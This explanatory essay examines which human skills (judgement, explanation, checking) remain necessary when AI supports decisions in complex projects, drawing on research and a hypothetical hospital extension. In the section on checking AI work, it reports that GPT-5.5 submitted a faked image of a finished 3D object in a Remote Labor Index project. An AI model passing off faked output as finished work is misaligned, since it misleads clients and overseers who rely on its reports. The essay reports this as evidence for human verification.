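# Which human skills remain essential when AI supports decisions: explanation, negotiation and advice in complex projects

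## What decision support does and what complex projects demand of people

Decision support is software that informs, recommends or prepares a decision for which a person or an organisation remains responsible. The idea is much older than current AI. A spreadsheet that compares two bids is decision support, and so is a program that works out which jobs on a building site must finish before others can start. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have widened what such software can do. They can draft a plan, summarise correspondence, suggest what to do about a late supplier and, if given access to email, write to the supplier.

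Research on generative AI in project management is still at an early stage. *A systematic review of generative AI usage for IT project management* (Anghel and Cioara, 2026) covers 30 studies, most of which used one of OpenAI's GPT models with carefully written instructions. Researchers had the models look for gaps and contradictions in lists of requirements, break a project into tasks and draft its documents. Forecasts of delivery dates and costs more often come from older statistical methods trained on the records of past projects. One study compared project plans by GPT-4 and a human project manager. The model covered a broad range of items in a consistent format, but the manager showed a better grasp of the particular situation. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model might well close that gap if it had everything the manager knew. In large projects, getting that information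 to the model is often the harder problem.

### From advice to autonomous action

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, whose operators worked a mechanical arm from a distance and could hand part of the job to a computer. The report introduced a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1, the person gets no help from the computer. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, it does so unless the person objects within a set time. From level 7 upwards, it acts without consulting the person. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10, the computer decides and acts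 without involving the person at all.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated in one function and much less so in another, so a single number for its level of automation leaves out a good deal. A scheduling tool, for example, might collect progress data from every site and compute a completion date with no human help, yet leave the response entirely to the manager.

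Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. The change is clearest in supervised automation, where a system does the work and a person monitors it, approves its output or takes over when it fails. Monitoring has its own risks, including automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, or to miss a problem the system did not flag) and skill decay, in which people become less able to work without the system once they stop practising.

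*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compares three roles from this range for language models in a bargaining experiment. An advisor makes a proposal, which the person accepts, changes or rejects. A coach waits for the person's own proposal and criticises it before the person acts on it. A delegate acts on the person's behalf without asking for approval at each step. Most chatbots are advisors by default, while Google's Guided Learning and OpenAI's Study Mode are coaches, and ChatGPT Agent is a delegate. The role depends on how people set the system up. Zhu and colleagues used the same underlying model for all three, and they note that the programming assistant Claude Code lets its user choose between planning only, asking before each edit and editing automatically.

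An advisor is at about level 4 or 5 on the ten-level scale, and a delegate is at level 7 or above. A coach has no obvious place on the scale, because the scale starts from what the computer proposes, while someone who works with a coach has to think first.

### What AI can do in December 2026

The strongest models now do expert technical work over long stretches. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, before their release in November, the two models helped engineers through software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and in 30 hours put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. It is harder to judge how far this ability carries over to ordinary paid work.

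*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) attempts to measure that with 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each project includes a written brief, the input files and the work a human professional delivered. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours and charged a median of $200. An AI agent, a model that can use software tools and take many steps by itself, gets the same brief and files. Three human evaluators then judge, by majority, whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The index is the percentage of projects that pass.

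In October 2025 the best agent had a pass rate of 2.5% on the projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on that round of tests, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Better models account for only part of the rise. In the July round the agents had up to 24 hours for each project, and the software around them included a second agent that inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction.

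For large projects, the exclusions matter as much as the score. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and they give project management as an example. They also included only projects whose brief and files contained enough information to finish the job. So in all 240 cases, someone had already found out what the client wanted and written it down.

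Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six AI models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of general capability.

### What makes a project complex

A complex project is a temporary undertaking whose parts depend on one another and whose parties have different information and interests. A large project can still be fairly simple, such as installing ten thousand identical shelves in a warehouse.

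A project that depends on many tasks can be much more likely to run late than any one of them. Suppose that ten tasks must all finish on time for the project to finish on time, and that each has a 95% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The project therefore has about a 40% risk of delay, although the person in charge of each task sees only a 5% risk. Real delays are seldom independent, since one late supplier can hold up several tasks, so a proper estimate has to include links between tasks that the official schedule may not show.

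Knowledge of those links is spread across many people. The electrician knows that the cable has not arrived and the buyer knows why, but neither of them writes the schedule. Stakeholders, the people and groups that a project affects or that can affect it, include the client, the contractor, regulators and neighbours, and they do not all want the same thing. A contractor who would have to pay for a delay has a reason to report progress optimistically, and that report becomes part of the data an AI uses to make its forecast.

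Complex projects differ from factory line work in two more ways. First, some conditions are unique to each project, such as the ground, the team or a rule change halfway through, so past projects are an imperfect guide no matter how many a system has learned from. Second, contracts fix who may order a change, who pays for it and who must notify whom. The best technical solution may therefore be one that no single party has the right to carry out.

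An imaginary public hospital is building an extension with a surgical ward and four operating theatres. Its contract with the main contractor sets a handover date and a payment for each week of delay. A specialist firm supplies the ventilation for the theatres under a contract with the main contractor, not the hospital. An inspector must approve the building before any patient enters it. The surgical staff plan to leave their old ward in the week after handover. Residents across the street object to building work at night.

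Six months before a hospital extension is due to be handed over, an AI system forecasts a 30% chance that it will be late. The system uses the schedule, the weekly site reports and the records of earlier projects. If its forecasts are accurate on average, about three in ten projects with that figure finish late. The hospital's project director must now recommend to the board whether to keep the date, pay for faster work or open the extension in stages.

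### Four reasons why a human skill may stay necessary

Arguments about which skills will survive AI often conflate different reasons a skill may remain necessary. One is performance, when people do the task better than AI. Another is information, when people know or can find out something the decision requires. A third is authority, when others require a person to make the decision and answer for it. A fourth is checking, when errors must be found and fixed.

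Performance gets most of the attention and is the least secure of the four. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions built in late 2023, experts with doctorates answered 65% correctly and the best model 39%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) recounts that models overtook the experts within roughly a year. The review finds the same pattern wherever a task is bounded, well specified and easy to grade. It also lists areas where people were still ahead, such as reliability over long tasks, truly new kinds of problems and knowing when one is wrong. Much of that evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and Margondai and colleagues note that the human lead was already shrinking. A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is a good reason not to base a career or staffing plan on performance alone.

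A more capable model still lacks information that is not in its files. A site manager may know what somebody muttered after last week's meeting, or be able to telephone a supplier and get an answer that the supplier would never put in writing. This reason for relying on people weakens as organisations record more and AI agents start to make their own enquiries, but people choose whom they tell things to, and better software does not determine that choice.

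Authority does not depend on how good the AI is. A law, a contract or a professional body may require a named person, or the other side in a deal may refuse to take a commitment from anyone else. Anghel and Cioara describe networks of cooperating AI agents as a direction for research, and even these leave final decisions under the oversight of human managers. Such requirements keep a person in the post, but signing a form takes no skill. Authority protects a skill only where the people who insist on a human decision also expect that human to understand and defend it.

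AI work still needs checking because it goes wrong in ways that are easy to miss. In one 3D modelling project in the July round of the Remote Labor Index, 新智元 reports, GPT-5.5 handed in a faked image of the finished object, and only someone who opened the 3D model and looked at its geometry could tell. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the company Scale AI, also tried using AI systems as judges instead of people. The AI judges ranked the systems in roughly the right order but overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. Newer models may judge better, and the critical second agent in the same tests did improve the work, so machines already do part of the checking.

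People can sometimes check work that they could not have done as well or as fast themselves. The human evaluators of the original index spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each verdict, while the work itself had taken a professional many hours. But they could compare the AI's version with a finished human one, which is rarely possible in real projects. A one-off project has no correct answer to compare with, so the checker has to know enough to notice what is missing.

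Suppose an AI finds the deadline clauses in a construction contract faster than an experienced contracts manager and overlooks fewer of them. Better performance is then no longer a reason to rely on the manager, but the manager may still know that the parties agreed last month to move one of the deadlines and have not yet written the change down. The contract may also require the client's named representative to give notice of a claim. And if the AI overlooks a clause, someone who knows what such contracts usually contain has to catch the mistake before the deadline passes.

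The skill that remains is somewhat different from the old one, because people read less from start to finish and do more asking, confirming and correcting. Margondai and colleagues expect human work in general to move this way, towards specifying what AI should do, verifying what it has done and overseeing it. They find the shift in experiments but so far hardly at all in labour-market data.

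## Judgement: framing the problem, weighing outcomes and finding missing risks

The hospital's project director has a forecast of a 30% chance of late handover but still does not know what to recommend. The forecast is a prediction, an estimate of what is or will be true. To make a recommendation, the director also needs judgement to decide what question to ask, which outcomes matter and how much, and whether the prediction applies to this project.

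In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) use "judgement" in a narrow sense, to mean working out how good or bad each possible result of an action would be. One of their examples is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. A machine can estimate the probability of fraud, but the bank also needs to know how much it would lose by refusing an honest customer or paying a thief. Agrawal and colleagues assume that a person has to spend time and effort discovering these values, which standard decision theory takes as given.

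### One forecast, two decisions

Suppose a late handover would cost the hospital £1 million, mostly through cancelled operations, and faster work would remove that risk for £200,000. The expected loss from doing nothing is £1 million multiplied by the probability of a late handover, so faster work is worth paying for when that probability is above 20%. At 30%, the expected loss is £300,000, so the director should recommend the faster work.

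Then someone asks the surgical staff whether they could manage in temporary wards for a few weeks. They could, and this would cut the loss from a late handover to £500,000, including the hire of the wards. The threshold is now £200,000 / £500,000, or 0.4. The forecast is still 30%, so the expected loss is £150,000. That is less than the £200,000 cost of faster work, so the director should recommend against it.

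A more accurate forecast would have changed the first decision only if it had fallen below 20%, and the second only if it had risen above 40%. Asking the staff one question helped more than a moderately better forecast could have.

The rule depends on simplifications. If faster work only reduced the risk from 30% to 10%, it would save £200,000 on average, just enough to cover its cost. A board that could not absorb a £1 million loss might pay to avoid one even when the risk was below the threshold. The £1 million also includes somebody's view of how much a longer wait for surgery matters, and it leaves out the effect on residents across the street, who would face more building work at night.

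### Does cheaper prediction make judgement more valuable?

*Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) argues that as AI prediction improves, income and power will depend more on who has good judgement. Their 2019 model shows why this might happen.

Suppose the hospital can keep its current plan, which is worth 6 on some scale, or open in stages, which is worth either 10 or 0. The value of opening in stages may depend on whether the ventilation arrives on time, but nobody has worked out its value in either case. On-time and late arrival are equally likely, and in each case opening in stages is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. Opening in stages is therefore worth 5 on average, so without further thought the hospital keeps its plan and gets 6.

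A perfect forecast of the ventilation does not help without judgement, because the hospital would know which case it was in but not how good opening in stages would be in that case. It would still get 6. If the director has no forecast but works out the value of opening in stages in both cases, there is a one-in-four chance that it is better in both, and the average result rises to 7. With both judgement and the forecast, the hospital opens in stages exactly when that is better, and the average is 8, which is 1 more than with judgement alone.

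In the model, better forecasts and better judgement reinforce each other only when judgement is neither very slow nor very quick. Thinking takes time, and a forecast spares the director from thinking about a case that will not happen. If judgement is so slow that it is never worth the delay, better forecasts do not lead anyone to use it. Further gains in judgement make the forecast less valuable when the director is already quick enough to work through both cases anyway.

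Agrawal and colleagues also note that people can write their judgement into software. A bank can decide once how to weigh fraud against annoyed customers, then apply that decision to millions of payments. That leaves people to judge the situations that a machine can predict but that arise too rarely for anyone to have decided the response in advance. Complex projects produce many of these. A hospital may face the choice about its temporary wards only once, so it would gain little from turning the answer into a rule.

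Experience can also lose value when much of its benefit was better prediction. Agrawal and colleagues discuss a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which an AI tool raised the number of problems call-centre workers solved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% among novice and low-skilled workers. The most experienced workers gained very little. The economists' explanation is that skilled agents had mainly been better at predicting which reply would work, and the tool could now do that for everyone.

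*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) separates "payoff judgment", knowing what to do in a given situation, from "opportunity judgment", noticing that something could be improved. In its simplest model, a worker keeps improving a piece of work until they can't spot another opportunity. If they have a chance g of spotting each next opportunity and each improvement is worth M, the expected total value is g × M / (1 − g). Someone with g = 0.5 gets M, while someone with g = 0.8 gets 4M. A tool that makes each improvement more valuable therefore helps the second person four times as much.

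That result assumes that the tool does not spot opportunities itself, but current AI often does. The case for payoff judgement is weaker even within the theory, because people using a tool may reduce their effort so much that their results don't improve. Agrawal and colleagues found little research that measures these skills separately. One exception is Roldán-Monés's experiment at a university debating competition, where AI helped weaker debaters to be clearer and stronger ones to be more credible and better at refutation. Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as AI replacing skill in execution and making judgement more valuable, but a debating score is a rather indirect measure of either.

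Employers had been asking for more decision-making for decades before generative AI. In *The Growing Importance of Decision-Making on the Job*, Deming (2021) estimates from the wording of job advertisements that the share of US jobs requiring decision-making rose from 6% in 1960 to 34% in 2018. Nearly half of the increase came after 2007, and most of the total increase occurred within occupations. Over roughly the same period, the peak earning age of full-time workers rose from the late 30s to the mid-50s. Deming attributes a substantial part of this change to the growth of decision-intensive jobs, in which earnings keep rising with experience for longer.

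Some of the rise may reflect how employers write advertisements, since the measure counts phrases such as "problem-solving" and combines old newspaper notices with a later vacancy database. Using the rise to predict the effect of AI is also a problem, because in Deming's model experienced workers decide well by predicting which action will succeed, and AI makes prediction easier. Deming noted that AI might have its largest effect in the jobs where experience had mattered most.

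### Can AI supply the judgement too?

In their 2019 model, Agrawal and colleagues made the now outdated assumption that only people can judge. At the time, they saw no way for an AI to work out what a person values, beyond rudimentary experiments in closed settings.

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that infers a person's preferences through conversation. It starts with 200 weighted guesses about how much the person cares about matters such as risk and fees. It then asks the question whose answer should reveal the most about how the person would rank the options, and adjusts the weights after each reply. It can ask the person to choose between two options or ask about a firm rule. It can also interpret remarks in ordinary language and add a new consideration partway through. In tests on choosing investments, GUIDE gave better recommendations after a few questions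 than either a language model alone or earlier methods, although mixing question types made its later results less stable.

The investors in those tests were simulated, so each had definite preferences for the system to discover. A hospital board may not yet have a view on how to weigh cancelled operations against night work, and its members may disagree once they start to discuss it. Still, a system that asked the board good questions would do part of a skilled adviser's job.

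AI can also propose objectives for a decision. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert had language models write sets of objectives for organisational and policy decisions. Most of the objectives were reasonable individually, but the sets left out important ones and repeated others. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, according to Kogod School of Business' *Our Approach to Learning*. These models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of what current models would miss.

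People also struggle to list their own objectives. In three studies, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) found that participants omitted nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant, and rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had thought of. The same happened in a strategic decision at a technology firm. If people recognise their objectives more easily than they produce them, an AI's list could be useful even with gaps. MCI's *Where AI Ends, Human Expertise Begins* describes a procedure by Simon and Siebert in which people write their own list before merging it with the AI's, which keeps the AI's list from limiting the discussion.

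*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) takes the objection furthest, arguing that AI now produces competent-looking judgement at almost no cost and that verification and legitimacy have become scarce instead. That seems right for the products of judgement, such as a ranked list of options with reasons, but it is less convincing for deciding what purpose the ranking should serve.

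A model that isn't told how to make a trade-off will still make one. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. All twelve were averse to risk, but to different degrees, so the recommended investment depended on which model was used. The models mostly ranked investments consistently, but the strength of a preference could change when an option moved to another place in the list, or when a third option was added that was plainly worse than one of the others. These changes matter most when a decision is close, as it would be for the hospital if the forecast were 21% and the threshold 20%.

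The models had to answer with a single token, the smallest unit of text they produce, so they could not reason first, which might have made their answers more consistent. Buchanan and Foster also trained a model to adopt a chosen attitude to risk, and it did so with high precision. A hospital could therefore have an AI that faithfully applied its board's attitude to risk, once the board had decided what that was.

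Weighing outcomes can be more a conflict than a calculation. In *Book review*, which discusses a textbook by Gans, Kasy (2026) argues that judgements about payoffs involve disagreements over whose objectives an AI should pursue. The hospital gains from night work, but the residents lose sleep. An AI can estimate both effects and suggest a compromise, but only the board, the planning authority or a court can determine how much the residents' interests count in the hospital's decision.

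### Which past projects count?

The 30% forecast also depends on judgement, because someone had to choose the earlier projects behind it. This choice is easiest to see in reference class forecasting, in which the forecaster picks a class of comparable past projects, finds out how far each one overran its planned cost or duration, and raises the new estimate accordingly. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky proposed the method to help planners who think through their own project step by step and pay too little attention to how such projects usually turn out.

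How much to add to an estimate depends on how much risk the client will accept. For rail projects, *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues) cites an increase of 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 68% for a 90% chance. On an estimate of £100 million, that means a budget of £140 million or £168 million. Both figures come from past projects, but the client has to choose between them.

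Choosing which class of past projects to use is harder. Suppose the hospital has records of 400 public buildings, of which 60 (15%) were late. Of the 40 that were hospital extensions, 12 (30%) were late. Only five of those extensions had operating theatres with separately supplied ventilation, and three of the five (60%) were late. With a threshold of 0.2, the rate for hospital extensions would justify faster work, but the rate for all public buildings would not. The rate for the five most similar projects would justify it even at a threshold of 0.4. But with only five projects, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 15% to 95%, so the 60% figure is almost useless by itself.

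Cantarelli and colleagues' review of the evidence shows the same difficulty. In a study of 52 projects, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam found that forecasts became more accurate as the projects in a class shared more properties, but less reliable as the class shrank. Batselier and Vanhoucke found that the method beat two common alternatives only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. Most studies in the review support the method, though a long-term study of a large Danish public project found no improvement in its cost estimates.

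Software can do some of this work. The review describes statistical measures of similarity and algorithms that group projects by several properties. In one study of oil and gas projects, machine learning trained on reference-class data clearly outperformed the basic method. But these tools cannot determine from the records whether an unrecorded difference matters. For example, if the hospital's ventilation supplier has just lost its chief engineer, the director has a reason to distrust the 30% figure.

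Reasons for departing from the reference class need some suspicion, because planners tend to believe that their project is unlike any other, and sponsors may lower their first estimate because they expect an increase later. A director who departs from the class should be able to say how the project differs from the others and how that difference would cause a delay. Deciding how much weight to give an AI's forecast against one's own is a separate skill, which belongs with advice.

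### Risks that nobody listed

An average from past projects combines the effects of many causes but doesn't show which one will cause the next problem. Caraeni, Shick and Lan (2026), in *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams*, tested how well people and AI find specific risks in advance. At a digital agency with 35 to 50 staff, three separate teams built the same web page for a client. Each team had six members with similar experience and worked in three two-week stages (sprints).

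For one team, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all the planning through claude.ai, and the people only carried out its plan. Another team planned without AI. In the hybrid team, Claude drafted the task list, the forecast and a first list of risks. The people then checked the estimates and held a compulsory session to look for further risks and write down their assumptions. Partway through the second sprint, the client unexpectedly asked every team to replace an animation library with a custom-built one.

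| | AI-only | Human-only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning time | 0.38 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Completion time | 78.5 hours | 91 hours | 82 hours |
| Forecast error | 8.3% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Share of work redone | 14.2% | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Risks listed in advance | 4 of 11 | 11 of 14 | 13 of 15 |
| Risk capture rate | 36.4% | 78.6% | 86.7% |
| Recovery from the client's change | 6.5 hours | 3.8 hours | 3.2 hours |
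| Total cost | $4,229 | $4,879 | $4,272 |

The AI-only plan left out a clash between the client's component library and the styling framework Claude had chosen. The team discovered it late and spent 7.2 hours fixing it. The human-only team had listed the same risk and set aside 1.5 hours to check for it. The hybrid team also found old styling rules hidden in the client's template, which neither of the other teams had listed. The client, who did not know which team had made which page, preferred the hybrid team's.

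The results fit the idea that people should lead the search for risks, but they are weak evidence for it. Each condition had only one team, so a more careful team would produce the same pattern as a better planning method. Caraeni and colleagues also designed the hybrid procedure after analysing the other two results, so they already knew what had gone wrong on the same task.

The teams' capture rates are based on different total numbers of risks, and each total depends partly on what the team noticed. If all three rates used a total of 15 risks, they would be 27%, 73% and 87%, which leaves the teams in the same order. The breakdown by type of risk is less reliable. It shows that the AI-only plan caught none of the "novel" risks, but the percentages for the other types already account for all 11 of that team's risks. It also gives the hybrid team 100% for every type, which contradicts its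 overall rate of 86.7%.

The statistical tests compare three sprints per team, so they cannot show whether other teams would differ in the same way. The reported p-values match one-sided tests, which count a difference only in the expected direction. For repeated work, the reported p-value for the difference between the AI-only and hybrid teams is 0.027. A two-sided test gives about 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

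The hybrid team's total cost was only 1% above the AI-only team's, but that figure is also uncertain because it is based on paying one person $47 an hour for planning. If all six members attended for the full 1.8 hours, planning cost about $508 instead of $85, and the gap grows to about 11%. That may still be worth paying to avoid a serious failure, especially on a project larger than one web page.

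A newer agent might well find most of the risks that the AI-only plan missed. Caraeni and colleagues say these risks were absent from the model's training data, but its lack of access to the client's systems seems a likelier explanation for missing them. Their examples are ordinary web development problems: the component clash, an expiring login token, an unavailable font and a layout that broke on phones. An agent with access to the client's code and accounts could build a test page, read the token's expiry date, request the font and try the layout at several screen sizes. Models that can help engineers with large software migrations should be able to do this. The experiment did not include such an agent, so we can only guess how many of the seven missed risks it would catch.

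Access would not have revealed everything. The client cited licensing concerns as the reason for replacing the animation library. An agent could have read the licence, but only the client could say whether its terms were acceptable. The AI-only arrangement also didn't assign anyone to ask the client. An agent instructed to question the client before planning would be a fairer test of AI. Likewise, the human-only team would have compared less favourably if it had skipped its risk discussion.

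### Which reasons hold for judgement?

People's performance is a poor reason to leave judgement to them. They forget their own objectives, exaggerate how special their project is and plan too optimistically, and an AI can help with all three. For a small, reversible choice, such as the order in which to paint two corridors, a project director may as well let the AI decide.

A better reason is that people may have information the AI lacks. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that in science, capable AI also makes it easier to choose between ideas and check them, but reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. In the hospital, the missing information may have to come from a conversation with the surgical staff. An AI could suggest that conversation and might even conduct it, so the lasting human contribution may come more from the staff who know the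 answer than from the director who asks.

Authority is the strongest reason to keep human judgement when a decision shifts burdens from one group to another. But that judgement may move to someone in a different job. Agrawal and colleagues ask whether radiologists should decide on a biopsy once a machine reads the scan, or whether another doctor should. Similarly, the chief surgeon may be better placed than the project director to judge how much a cancelled operation matters.

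People also need to check the estimated loss, because a wrong value can reverse a decision without making the forecast look odd. Someone has to notice that the £1 million figure assumes there are no temporary wards. The board may then ask why the figure has fallen to £500,000, and whoever answers will need to understand both numbers.

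## Explanation: testing the AI's reasons and giving reasons to others

When the hospital's board asks the project director to explain a recommendation, it may want an account of how the AI produced its output, an argument that the recommendation is right, or a justification it can give to the people the decision affects. An explanation that meets one of these needs may not meet the others.

### Three kinds of explanation

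Suppose the AI that forecast a 30% risk of late handover also recommends paying £200,000 for faster work, some of it at night. It reports that late deliveries from the ventilation supplier raised the forecast more than any other factor, and that without them the risk would be 18%. This may accurately describe how the model produced the forecast, but the forecast is still wrong if the delivery records are out of date.

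The case for faster work could be sound even if the software's explanation of how it reached that conclusion were false. The board can check, without knowing anything about the model, that the expected loss of £300,000 exceeds the cost of £200,000. But that comparison doesn't give the residents across the street a reason to accept the noise.

The director might then give the residents a good justification: patients would otherwise wait longer for surgery, the hospital first tried to find a daytime schedule, the loudest work will stop at 11 p.m., and a named person will deal with complaints. Even if all of this is honest and considerate, the decision could still be a mistake because nobody asked the surgical staff about temporary wards, which would make faster work poor value.

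*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) defines an AI explanation as faithful if it reflects the model's actual computation, plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and useful if it helps them achieve a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful and give people unjustified confidence. None of the three terms covers whether the hospital has treated its neighbours fairly.

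### When does an AI's explanation improve a decision?

Many researchers hoped that people would notice when an AI gave bad reasons and reject its answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people, who either judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The study used questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. On the beer reviews, the AI alone scored 84% and unaided people scored 82%, while people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%.

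Adding explanations did not significantly improve on that in any of the three tasks. The explanations tended to make people accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. For example, someone told by an AI only that a maze has a way out must solve the maze to check, but someone shown the path can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighting the words that led an AI to classify a film review as positive doesn't make the answer easier to check, because the reader must still weigh the whole review.

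Fok and Weld list 29 earlier results. Explanations clearly helped people and AI together outperform either alone in only five of them, and in all five the explanations let people verify the answer. Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known, so the pattern could partly reflect how they sorted them.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people reject an AI's wrong answers. An AI suggested the exit from a maze and was right 80% of the time. For half of the participants it also drew its path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. The drawn path made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, but on the largest, which took much more work to solve unaided, it led people to accept fewer wrong exits. A path written out as "left, up, right"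 did not help in the same way, because people had to trace it themselves. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when the reward for accuracy was bigger, which suggests that they weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

Project recommendations are usually harder to verify than a path through a maze. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest. A path to one exit shows that someone can reach it, but not that the others are further away. Fok and Weld therefore expect, though they did not test it, that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, an argument for opening the hospital in stages can show that staging would work without showing that it is better than the alternatives. To compare them, the director needs the costs of staging, of faster work and of keeping the current plan, all based on the same assumptions.

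The director cannot verify the 30% forecast in advance, since it is compatible with both a late and an on-time handover, but can still check the delivery records, the choice of past projects and the arithmetic. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider these checks more important than whether the explanation is faithful. Faithfulness matters more to someone auditing the system or deciding whether to use it on the next project.

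### What changed with language models

Earlier systems mostly explained their answers with highlighted words or numerical weights. Language models write fluent reasons for almost any answer, including wrong ones. Three experiments measured how often people accepted right and wrong answers with different kinds of support.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions with two possible answers. A fictional AI answered half of them wrongly, and its answers sometimes included an explanation, links to sources or both.

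*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used science and mathematics problems that most participants could not solve. Each group of about 25 people saw the AI's answer either alone or with one kind of explanation, such as the reasoning trace, which is the text a model generates before it answers.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict with a click.

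| Study | What people saw with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing more | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing more | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
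| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Warren and colleagues | Documents and certainty score | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| | The same, with reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| | The same, with reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The tasks differ too much to compare results across studies, but the comparisons within each study are informative. Kim and colleagues found, as earlier studies had, that explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Providing sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. Some people also caught mistakes because the explanation contradicted itself. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers in those cases, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

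People used evidence much more when it was part of the task screen. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. The explanations had no statistically significant effect on how often people relied on the AI, so they did not have the harmful effect seen elsewhere. But they did reduce reading, since 83% of people without a written explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one.

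In the study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. They conclude that traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. Arguments for and against the answer were the most promising format because they also reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but only by about seven points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found that two-sided explanations reduced over-reliance, but not to a significantly lower level than with an ordinary search engine.

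*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest improvement. On LSAT questions where the AI was right 60% of the time, people who saw only its answer scored 48.5%. Those who also saw an explanation by GPT-5 scored 72.5%, better than the AI alone. They accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, although they still missed over half of the wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues had found no such benefit on the same kind of question, so better-written explanations may be starting to help. The study had only 20 people in each group, so the result needs repeating.

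The benefit of explanations did not extend to visual puzzles. When 27 people saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same but made them more confident. This fits the verification argument, because readers can check a written argument against the text of a logic question more easily than they can match a description to a pattern of shapes.

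A more accurate model's mistakes can be harder to spot. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well readers could tell right answers from wrong ones after reading a model's justification. The most accurate of seven models tended to do worst on this measure, mainly because their wrong answers came with more convincing reasons. Most of the readers were AI models, whose verdicts agreed only moderately with those of 19 students, and the models that wrote the justifications are no longer the strongest. Adding new information, such as disagreements among several attempts at the same problem or the results of an outside fact-check, helped readers, but changing the style of a justification did not.

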